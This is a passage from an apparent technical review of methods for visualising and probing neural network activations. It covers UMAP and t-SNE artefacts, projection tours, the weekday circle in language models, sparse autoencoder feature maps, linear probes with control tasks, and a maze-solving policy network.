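The first case varies the balance between attraction and repulsion in a layout of 70,000 Fashion-MNIST images. At the setting that resembles UMAP, 96 images form a tight cluster among shirts, dresses and pullovers, far from the main group of trousers. All 96 show short trousers, whose compact outline resembles that of a top. At the ForceAtlas2 setting, where repulsion is weaker relative to attraction, these images spread across the layout. The paper concludes that the cluster results from repulsion and doesn't reflect real structure.

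That conclusion seems too strong. A cluster made up entirely of short trousers reflects a real similarity between the images, even if the map exaggerates how compact the group is. Böhm and colleagues also found that strong repulsion preserves more of the nearest neighbours, so the ForceAtlas2 map may have scattered a genuine group. A direct test would count how many of each image's 15 nearest neighbours in the original data are also among the 96. If the group were chosen at random, the average would be about 0.02.

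The second case uses gene activity measurements from 276,000 cells of the developing mouse brain rather than neural network activations. UMAP splits the cells of the choroid plexus, a tissue that produces cerebrospinal fluid, into two distant clusters, but these cells stay together in a tour of the first eight principal components. Blood cells form a separate cluster in the UMAP plot but not in the tour. A gradual progression among early embryonic cells appears in both.

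The third case compares four language models that turn text into lists of numbers. dtour shows UMAP maps of three million paper titles and abstracts, one map per model. About 1,200 papers form a compact cluster in the map for the newest model, F2LLM, but are scattered in the other three. Around 84% of these papers are research on physics education. The dtour paper suggests that F2LLM groups them by pedagogical style, whereas SPECTER2, a model trained on citations, places them with their subfields. But physics education is also a topic, so grouping by topic could produce the same cluster. Texts on other subjects written in an educational style would help distinguish the two explanations.

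### Can a tour show that a cluster is false?

For the mouse cells, dtour relies on the rule that any structure visible in UMAP but not in the tour of the principal components must come from UMAP, because UMAP received those components as its input. The rule would hold if the tour showed everything in the components, but it shows only some views of them. It pairs the first component with the second, the second with the third, and so on, while eight components make 28 pairs and infinitely many other views. If UMAP received more than eight components, the tour also leaves out the rest.

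Suppose the eight components have almost equal variances of about 1, as the softmax components did, and the data fall into two equal, bell-shaped groups along the direction that weights all eight equally. The groups have means of −0.9 and 0.9, and each has a standard deviation of 0.44. The table compares this direction with the most favourable direction in a plot of any two components.

| | Along the true direction | In a plot of two components |
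|---|---|---|
| Averages of the groups | −0.90 and 0.90 | −0.45 and 0.45 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Shape | Two humps | One hump |

Two equal bell curves merge into one hump when their averages are less than two standard deviations apart, so none of the 28 plots would show the gap. UMAP uses distances in all eight dimensions, so it could well separate the groups. An analyst following dtour's rule would then dismiss a real division as an artefact.

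A grand tour of all eight components would eventually reveal this gap, but some structure is invisible in every linear view. If one group fills a thin shell of radius 1 and another a thin shell of radius 3 around the same centre, dots from the larger shell cover those from the smaller one in every view. In eight dimensions, 30% of the larger shell's dots land within the smaller shell's disc. Given enough points, each point's nearest neighbours lie in its own shell, so a neighbour graph separates the two completely.

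Linear views never enlarge distances, so two clusters that are separate in any linear view of the components are also separate in the components themselves. Failing to find such a view is only weak evidence that there is no gap. For the choroid plexus cells, the neighbour graph offers a more direct test. If many cells in one UMAP cluster have their nearest neighbours in the other, the map has separated neighbouring cells, and if hardly any do, the split probably reflects something in the data.

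Viewers may also disagree about whether a map and a tour match. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a thesis chapter, describes an experiment in which people judged whether a map and a tour showed the same simulated data. The data had three clusters of different shapes and sizes. UMAP and t-SNE showed the distances between the clusters so differently that people interpreted the data differently.

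### The dispute over two-dimensional maps

Biologists have argued most fiercely about these maps, because they use them to identify cell types. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter called t-SNE and UMAP unreliable for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues summarise the paper's evidence as showing high distortion and frequent errors in neighbourhoods and clusters. Chari and Pachter also fitted cell data into the outline of an elephant and argued that, by their measures, the usual maps were just as arbitrary. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) quotes Pachter's complaint that UMAP has no theory and no guarantees.

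Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room* (2024). They accepted that the maps don't preserve distances but considered the measures inadequate. On measures of how well a map keeps neighbours and cell types together, t-SNE and UMAP did far better than the elephant. (Berens and Kobak are also two of the three researchers behind the sweep from attraction to repulsion.)

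Both sides therefore agree that distances between clusters are unreliable. They disagree about whether the maps preserve enough of each point's neighbourhood to be useful. Theory supports each side in part. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE will separate clusters that start far enough apart, so t-SNE does have some guarantees. A newer result by the same group shows that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all possible datasets. Real data may be among the exceptions, but only measurements on the particular dataset can show whether it is.

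Problems arise when people use a map to judge something it doesn't preserve. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separation between labelled classes. The papers regularly used them for both kinds of task. More than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method, and some researchers in the follow-up interviews regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". About half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also unsuitable, so the problem isn't confined to nonlinear maps.

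They list t-SNE as suitable for finding outliers, mainly because people in a user study did best with t-SNE and UMAP, but Bergam and colleagues call it the wrong tool for that. The two results may concern different things, since a viewer can spot a dot at the edge of a cluster even when the map doesn't show how far away it really is. An analyst who cares about outliers should look at distances in the original activations.

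The classification also covers maps of a layer's activations coloured by class, which are very common in neural network research. According to Jeon and colleagues, such a map can show how much the classes mix, but it tends to exaggerate the distance between them. If the clusters look further apart in layer 10 than in layer 5, the network may have separated the classes better, or the map may have enlarged a gap that was already there. A linear view along the line between two class averages, drawn at the same scale for both layers, would show which explanation is right.

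## Exploring the activations of language models

An analyst can't begin by dragging handles on a layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, because the layer has 4,096 unnamed axes, whereas the digit classifier's last layer has ten named ones. A few extremely long activations can also squash all the others into a small blob, and the data are too large to view without reducing them first. Researchers therefore process the activations heavily before viewing them, and this processing largely determines what the picture can show.

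### Collecting and shrinking the data

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, describe their preparations step by step. They ran LLaMA-7B and GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, on passages from books published before 1919. Each block of these models contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For every token, the researchers recorded six lists of numbers per block:

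1. the rescaled copy of the residual stream that attention receives
2. the output of attention
3. the residual stream after the model has added that output
4. the rescaled copy of the residual stream that the MLP receives
5. the output of the MLP
6. the residual stream after the model has added that output too

The second and fifth lists show what one component contributes, while the third and sixth show the running total.

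Ning and colleagues used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA, or 131,072 tokens for each model. With 32 blocks and six lists per block, LLaMA produces about 25 million activations, which would take up 412 gigabytes at four bytes per number. They used PCA to cut each LLaMA activation from 4,096 numbers to 512, which reduces the total to 52 gigabytes.

They report that this has minimal impact on their results, which concern large patterns, but PCA could still discard a rare pattern. If one token in 10,000 moves 10 units along some direction and the others don't move at all, the variance along that direction is only 0.01. Meaningless variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 along another direction has a variance of 0.04, so PCA would discard the rare pattern first.

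### What a very long activation does to the picture

In the middle blocks of both models, the activation of a text's first token lies much further from the origin than those of the other tokens. When Ning and colleagues fed in each token of the vocabulary on its own, the vast majority also produced activations very far from the origin. The special marker that normally starts LLaMA's input therefore isn't the cause. Other researchers had already described the effect in 2024 and suggested that the model uses these activations partly as a constant that it can add elsewhere.

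One such token can spoil a view. Suppose the activations in a text of 2,048 tokens have a variance of 1 in every direction, except that the first token's activation lies 100 units from the mean of the others. It raises the variance along its own direction to about 6, so that direction becomes the first principal component. Nearly all the other dots lie within three units of their mean, so they fill only about 6% of the picture's width.

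Ning and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out the first token in most pictures. In many, they also divided each activation by its length, so that only its direction counted. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). This scaling also helps when comparing layers, because activations get longer from block to block and the last blocks would otherwise dominate the view. With scaling, the layers form a clear progression from early to late.

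They also ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place. PCA then finds the directions along which the average squared distance from the origin is largest, instead of those with the largest variance. If the whole cloud of points lies to one side of the origin, the first component mostly points towards the middle of the cloud and may show little about how the points differ from each other.

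### What averaging brings out and removes

Even after these steps, the pictures had too many dots to be readable, so Ning and colleagues averaged the activations over passages, positions in the text or layers, depending on what they wanted to see. The table summarises the effect of each step.

| Step | What it brings out | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| PCA to 512 numbers | Large patterns, at a manageable size | Directions with little variance |
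| Leaving out the first token | Differences among the other tokens | The first token's unusual length |
| Scaling to length 1 | Differences in direction | Growth in length from block to block |
| Averaging over passages | Position in the text and layer | What each passage is about |
| Averaging over positions | Layer, and differences between passages | Position in the text |
| Averaging over passages and layers | Position in the text | Nearly everything else |

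Averaging can also make groups look more separate than they are. Suppose two groups of activations have centres 1 unit apart and a standard deviation of 1 each. They overlap so much that assigning each activation to the nearer centre would be wrong 31% of the time. If each dot is the average of activations from 64 independent passages, the standard deviation falls to 0.125 and the groups are eight standard deviations apart, so the picture would show a wide gap that doesn't exist between individual activations.

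### Attention and MLP outputs

The study's main finding is that attention and the MLP write to different parts of activation space. Ning and colleagues took the outputs of both components from seven of GPT-2's 12 blocks and 22 of LLaMA's 32, leaving out the earliest and latest blocks. In the PCA views, attention outputs from many different blocks lie in one region and MLP outputs in another. PCA doesn't use labels for the two components, so it didn't force the groups apart. But each dot is an average over passages, so individual outputs may overlap much more.

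The researchers also made UMAP maps without averaging. They computed each map from 100,000 randomly chosen activations and placed a different 500,000 on it. They measured distance by the angle between activations, which ignores their length. In both models, the two kinds of output again occupied separate regions. UMAP tends to exaggerate gaps, but it doesn't share the weakness of the averaged views, so the agreement between them makes the separation fairly credible. Counting nearest neighbours in the original space would be a more direct test.

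It is less clear what the separation means. The two components do different things and have different weights, so it isn't surprising that their outputs differ. Ning and colleagues believe nobody had documented the pattern before, but they didn't alter the outputs to test whether the model depends on it.

A reviewer asked how stable the UMAP maps were. The GPT-2 maps looked much the same in every run. The LLaMA maps sometimes contained a few remote outliers, which compressed the other dots into a small part of the picture. The separation remained visible among the compressed dots each time, so the instability affects the maps' readability more than it affects the finding.

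The researchers traced the outliers by going through 15 of the 64 passages by hand. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 activations, at a full stop. Another had 137, nearly all at a vertical bar used for formatting. The formatting outliers pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The outlier at the full stop had a similarity of only about 0.08 to one of them, yet UMAP put them in almost the same place.

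The researchers spent a day adjusting UMAP's settings but couldn't get rid of the outliers, and computing the map from 500,000 activations instead of 100,000 made them worse. This may be because UMAP pushes away any group with no links to the rest, though the researchers didn't test this. If every point has 15 neighbours, a group needs at least 16 members to be separate from the rest, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a group that large.

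### How the models represent position

GPT-2 learns a separate list of numbers for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own list at the start. Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia had reported in 2022 and 2023 that these lists form a helix. In three dimensions, a helix places position t at

(cos ωt, sin ωt, ct)

where ω sets how fast it turns and c how fast it climbs. Seen from the end it is a circle, and from the side it is a wave.

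Ning and colleagues averaged the running totals over passages and middle layers, reduced them to six numbers with PCA, and plotted all 15 pairs. For GPT-2, a regular pattern appears in all 15 plots, so the structure needs more than three dimensions. This confirms that the helix persists into the middle of the model. But the averaging had already removed most other differences, so the plots don't show how much position contributes to an ordinary activation.

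LLaMA encodes position inside the attention component instead of in such lists, by rotating some of the numbers that attention compares. In plots of the first few components, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The researchers saw no pattern in the other components. They couldn't tell whether the tail comes from the rotations or from attention itself, whose output may become more stable as it draws on more earlier tokens.

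### How researchers found the weekday circle

The best-known shape in a language model is the circle formed by the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it by searching sparse autoencoder features, rather than raw activations, for structures that take up more than one direction. An autoencoder could describe any point on a circle with two perpendicular features, but both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity requirement discourages. It tends instead to learn many features, each pointing to a different part of the circle, so the method groups these features to recover the whole circle.

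1. Group features that point in similar directions.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the features in one group, and skip it if none of them is active.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along pairs of principal components and look for a shape.

In GPT-2, three groups of features formed circles, one for the days of the week in calendar order, one for the months, and one for the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a newer model. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the features responded, so the whole shape was more like a cone, and the default PCA view of the first two components would have shown it only from the side.

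Engels and colleagues also developed two scores, so that a computer could rank the groups. One asks whether the two coordinates of a view, a and b, are really independent. It uses their mutual information,

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

and takes the lowest value over all rotations of the view. For a round bell-shaped cloud, the score is zero. For a circle it stays high, because knowing the horizontal position always narrows the vertical position down to two values. The other score is the largest share of dots that lie in a narrow straight band. It is high if the view merely combines separate features that are never active together. Seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 2/7, or 29%, because no line passes through more than two corners.

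Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Under another way of combining the scores, the months fell to 105th. The researchers, who knew what a calendar looks like, had already picked out all three by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores can recover groups people have already recognised. The researchers say they may have failed to interpret other high-ranking groups, and a shape with no familiar counterpart would be much easier to overlook.

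### Changing the day inside the model

Seeing a circle doesn't show that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues therefore gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", for all seven days and intervals of one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 right, and guessing a day at random would get 7.

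For the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation of the day's token to another place on the circle. They fitted a linear probe that maps activations onto a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). To change Monday into Thursday, they set the activation's position on the circle to Thursday's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. If the model uses this position to represent the day, an answer of Wednesday should become Saturday. In early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the token's whole activation at that layer.

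### Do the questions create the circle?

The original study already provides some evidence that the circle is not just a product of the test questions. Answering which day is two days after Monday involves counting around the week, so the questions might produce a circle that plays no part when the model processes ordinary text. But the feature groups came from a general search that didn't rely on these questions. In Mistral, changing the day in the plane found by that search worked nearly as well as changing it in the plane fitted to the questions, and it transferred better to neighbouring layers.

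Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give further evidence that the shape matters. They used PCA to reduce activations from a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 numbers, averaged the activations that shared a correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved activations along this curve in 50 steps, the model's answer probabilities shifted smoothly from each day to the next.

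When they moved in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. This may be because a straight line can pass near the centre of the circle, where no day is much closer than the others. On a circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, at a point where all seven days are between 0.80 and 1.22 away. These experiments also used arithmetic questions, so they show that following the curve gives natural answers to such questions, but they can't show that the curve exists without them.

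In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the questions create the circle. They used plain sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", as well as 49,678 excerpts from web pages that ended in the name of a day. The circle appeared in both, so the questions don't create it. For every curve they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven average activations also followed the order of the calendar. This would be unlikely by chance, because seven points can form 360 closed routes.

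In the web text, however, the seven days did not separate cleanly at first. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. The researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven. This removed what the preceding words had added to every day equally. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, leaving seven clear clusters in the same arrangement.

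### Seven points or a continuous ring

The same study found almost nothing between the seven clusters. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but found that they were at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time of day, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

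They also moved the activation halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length along a direction outside the plane of the circle, which they had derived from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

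When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the direction of one of the two days, so ambiguous sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either.

A further test measured how much small changes to an activation in layer 2 affected later layers. The effect was relatively small near each of the seven days and larger between them, so moving steadily around the circle in layer 2 changed the output in steps. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appeared when the change was made late in the model, where few layers remain to sharpen them.

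Some of these steps occur because the output vocabulary has seven separate names for the days. Excluding those names made the steps smaller but didn't remove them. The days of the week are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a concept like colour. For the week, though, the evidence from text and interventions is strong enough to say that the curve drawn through the seven points mostly passes through empty space.

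### A circle that doesn't do the arithmetic

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions using ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question into another. After they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into an addition, the model output the sum, here 14 or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, the circle can't be found reliably until layers 22 to 25, after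 the answer has begun to emerge.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day or month the model started from. The model can read that starting point from a circle and still do the addition another way. But the circle led researchers to expect the wrong calculation. A picture of activations shows how information is arranged at one point in the model, but finding out how the model uses that information takes a different kind of experiment.

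### Still pictures instead of tours

Nobody seems to have published a finding about a recent language model that they first noticed in a continuous tour and then confirmed with a separate test. Ning and colleagues used grids of still plots, and Engels and colleagues looked at still plots of principal components. The comparison of four language models in *dtour* moves between nonlinear maps, and its explanation for the physics-education cluster has not been tested. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which presents the work by Wurgaft and colleagues to a wider audience, has a slider that moves an activation around the weekday circle. The slider illustrates a curve that the researchers had already fitted.

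This may reflect researchers' habits more than the merits of tours. Once PCA has reduced the data to six components, all 15 pairwise plots fit on a page and a tour seems less necessary. A tour would still show the views between those plots, which could matter for a shape like a helix. Nobody appears to have compared tours with pairwise plots on the same language model.

### Maps of learned features

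In all the pictures so far, each dot is an activation or an average of several. Another kind of map has one dot for each sparse autoencoder feature. It catalogues what the autoencoder has learned, but doesn't by itself show which features are active for a given text.

To label a feature, researchers usually collect passages in which it is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to arrange 16,384 labelled features from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. Many of the features concern programming, which the researchers attribute to the training data. In a similar map of Llama features by Goodfire, many features for formatting tokens and for stock phrases from chat data appear as isolated dots or small clusters at the edge.

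Maps with tens of thousands of dots are hard to read, so *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a multi-level map called Concept Explorer. It takes random walks through a neighbour graph and makes the most frequently visited features into landmarks. The top map shows only landmarks, and selecting one opens a more detailed map of the features around it. Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. Among the punctuation features, they found one specific to dashes and list markers. A landmark for symbols opened into 20 features, including groups for programming tokens and for list separators.

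The map places features according to the text of their descriptions, so two features are close together if another language model described them in similar words, even if they point in unrelated directions in activation space. The researchers marked the relevant token in each passage with double angle brackets before asking for a description, and some descriptions mention these brackets as though they had been in the original text. One group on the map is partly about placeholder markers of this form, so it may reflect the labelling procedure rather than SmolLM2. The only evaluation is this worked example by the developers, with no independent users.

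SAE Semantic Explorer starts from concepts the user supplies. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded into it 1,448 everyday concepts, such as animals and foods, and 1,683 academic ones. For each concept, the program finds Gemma 2 2B features with a matching description. It then displays these features in a UMAP projection next to a ball mapper graph.

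The program draws this graph by picking some features as centres and putting a ball of fixed radius around each, so that every feature lies in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Suppose four features lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth at 10. Balls of radius 1 around 0 and 2 both contain the feature at 1, so their nodes are linked, while the node for the ball around 10 has no links. The program measures distances in the original space, so the graph can reveal errors in the UMAP map.

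In one case, two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours, but UMAP distorted how close they were. In another, a single ball held features for sugar, honey and bees, linking the foods to the animals. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the graph had many smaller ones. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the first layer and better separated in the last. Yan and colleagues present these as a few representative cases and acknowledge that the cases depend on the quality of the automatic descriptions. They didn't test whether the tool helps other people find things, or whether the patterns affect what the model does.

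*Striatica* (2026) shows the features of the smallest GPT-2 model in three dimensions. Its developer, an independent researcher, reports finding several geometric properties that existing two-dimensional tools don't show, but the announcement doesn't describe these properties or mention any evaluation.

All these maps treat a feature as the basic unit, which is a problem for structures like the weekday circle. According to Goodfire, sparse autoencoders keep the geometry of curved structures but split it across many redundant features, which researchers then have to regroup. On a feature map, the week would appear as separate dots, perhaps near one another, with nothing to show that they belong to one circle. Engels and colleagues saw the circle by grouping the features and then plotting activations.

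## Exploration compared with probing for a named property

A researcher who already suspects that a layer encodes some property can train a probe for it instead of exploring projections. The probe gives a definite answer, but only about that property. By exploring, researchers can find questions nobody had thought of, though they can rarely answer them that way. A maze-solving network is a good example of the difference because people have studied it both ways.

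### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer encodes the past tense.

1. Run many sentences through the network and record the activation x for each. Label it 1 if the sentence is in the past tense and 0 if it isn't.
2. Set some of the sentences aside.
3. Using the rest, find a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and a constant b. Choose them so that the probability P in the formula below is high for sentences labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0.
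4. Calculate P for the sentences set aside, count anything above 50% as past tense, and report the share of correct answers.

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. In the example of the two slices of bread, a probe trained with labels for A and B might learn w = (2, 2, 0) and b = 0. The activation (3, −1, 3) from slice A then has a sum of 4 and a probability of 98%, while (1, −3, 3) from slice B has a sum of −4 and a probability of 2%. PCA ranks this direction last, but the probe can find it directly because it uses the labels.

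*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains a probe of this kind at every layer of a language model to detect errors. It keeps the probe linear because a probe with hidden layers could score well by combining activations in complicated ways that don't correspond to any direction in activation space.

### What a high score shows

A high score on the sentences set aside shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, the second number holds the tense, and the next layer multiplies it by zero. A probe could read the tense perfectly from the first layer's output, although nothing later in the network depends on it. GPT-2's weekday circle may be a real example, since the model answers questions about weekdays hardly better than chance.

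The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the property. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on negated statements. For instance, a probe that had learned to recognise familiar word combinations might rate "Paris is not in France" as true because "Paris" and "France" often appear together.

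*Probing the Probes* (2025) suggests that this problem is common. The study compared ordinary linear probes for a concept with probes deliberately trained on features that correlate with the concept but aren't part of it, and found that accurate probes often relied heavily on such features. The usual held-out score doesn't reveal this, because the held-out inputs come from the same collection and contain the same correlation.

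### Control tasks

A probe with enough freedom can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this happens. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

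| Probe | Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. Probes on ELMo's first layer have higher accuracy than probes on its second but lower selectivity, which suggests that they rely more on recognising individual words. Even a probe on an untrained layer above ELMo's word representations reaches 96.3% accuracy, so a score in the high nineties is weak evidence of what the trained layers have learned.

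A control task is informative because each word keeps the same random tag from sentence to sentence, so a probe can memorise the tags and apply them to new sentences. Some later descriptions simplify this, such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which describes a control task as giving random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, memorising would not help on new sentences, and any probe would score near chance.

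A good control therefore has to reproduce any shortcut a probe might use. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a model's written-out reasoning into an attempt to answer directly, and trains probes to predict which states will correct the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperform this control, so they must be detecting something other than position.

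*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. It tested a method that reads out parts of speech through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the layer.

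### How the two approaches differ

| | Probe | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst must know first | The property, and its label for many inputs | Which inputs and which layer to look at |
| Small differences between activations | Detectable if the labels line up with them | Usually lost among larger ones |
| Form of the answer | A score and a direction | A picture that someone has to interpret |
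| Where the time goes | Labelling, after which more layers cost little | Watching views and inspecting individual inputs |
| Typical error | Finding something that accompanies the property | Reading meaning into an accident, or overlooking a pattern |

A probe can be far more sensitive than exploration. Suppose a layer has 4,096 numbers and a property shifts the activation by 0.4 along one direction. Within each group, the standard deviation along this direction is 0.1, and the variance along every other direction is 1. The best cut-off is two standard deviations from each group's average, so a probe that finds the direction is right 98% of the time. PCA ranks this direction last because its variance is only 0.05. In a random view, the gap between the groups shrinks to about 0.009, while the cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1. A grand tour that turns at one radian per second reaches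 about 1,600 random planes in an hour, and the gap would almost certainly be invisible in all of them.

Variance still has some effect on probes, however, because researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise. To separate the groups by 4 in the weighted sum, the probe needs a weight of 10 along the direction in the example. If an accompanying property shifts the activation by 4 along another direction, a weight of 1 is enough. The penalty is normally proportional to the square of the weight, so it is 100 times smaller for the accompanying property, and the probe will tend to rely on that property instead. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes whitening the activations first, which is the same rescaling as sphering in projection pursuit. The study reports that this can make probes considerably more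 robust, even if the researcher doesn't know which correlation to worry about.

### Finding the goal of a maze-solving network

The maze network controls a mouse that should find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the network represents the location of the cheese, and whether this representation steers the mouse.

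They found it without training a probe. They placed the cheese at different points in the same maze and looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 numbers in all. In 11 of the channels, the high values moved with the cheese. The researchers identified these channels by eye, so they too were looking at pictures, but they knew from their question what to change and what to watch for.

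To test the finding, they replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. They did this for 200 mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also a little about the rest of the maze.

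Mini and colleagues then redirected the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although some places were hard to send it to. The researchers measured success by the average probability of each step towards the target, which was 0.647 in smaller mazes. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. They concluded that the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

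The developer of ndisp later used his hyperbrush and rgb-projection tools to colour the activations of the same network, including the layer that Mini and colleagues had edited. The cheese didn't show up. He thought this was probably a shortcoming of the tools, but said it might also be due to the cheese's position in the maze he examined or how he had used the tools. He also suggested that the signal might be subtle and lie between the clusters that his colours picked out.

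This last explanation is plausible because the signal is probably small. A colouring shows all 256 grid positions at once, but the cheese probably affects only a few of them, mainly in 11 of the 128 channels, while walls and corridors shape the rest. Mini and colleagues cancelled out the walls and corridors by comparing copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese. An analyst can set up such a comparison only after deciding that the cheese matters.

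This is one student's experience with one network and a prototype he called buggy and hard for others to use. He judged his results too subjective to support firm conclusions. A better tool, or the same tool on several mazes, might have revealed the cheese. Still, he knew from the earlier study that something was missing from his pictures, but he would have had no reason to suspect it with an unfamiliar network.

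### Unasked questions and absent properties

The best argument for exploration is that it can reveal properties nobody has thought to probe for. For example, people could see the digits 1 and 7 jump to their corners late in training without having singled out those digits beforehand. A picture also shows how values are arranged. Seven probes, one for each day of the week, could score equally well whether the days formed a circle in calendar order or seven scattered clusters.

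The best argument for probes is that they can give a meaningful negative result. Suppose a probe is right on 50.3% of 10,000 held-out inputs, half of which have the property. The standard error is 0.5 points, so the researcher can be fairly sure that this probe's true accuracy is below about 51.3%. An analyst who sees no sign of the property in a tour can't tell whether it is absent, too faint to see or visible only from another angle.

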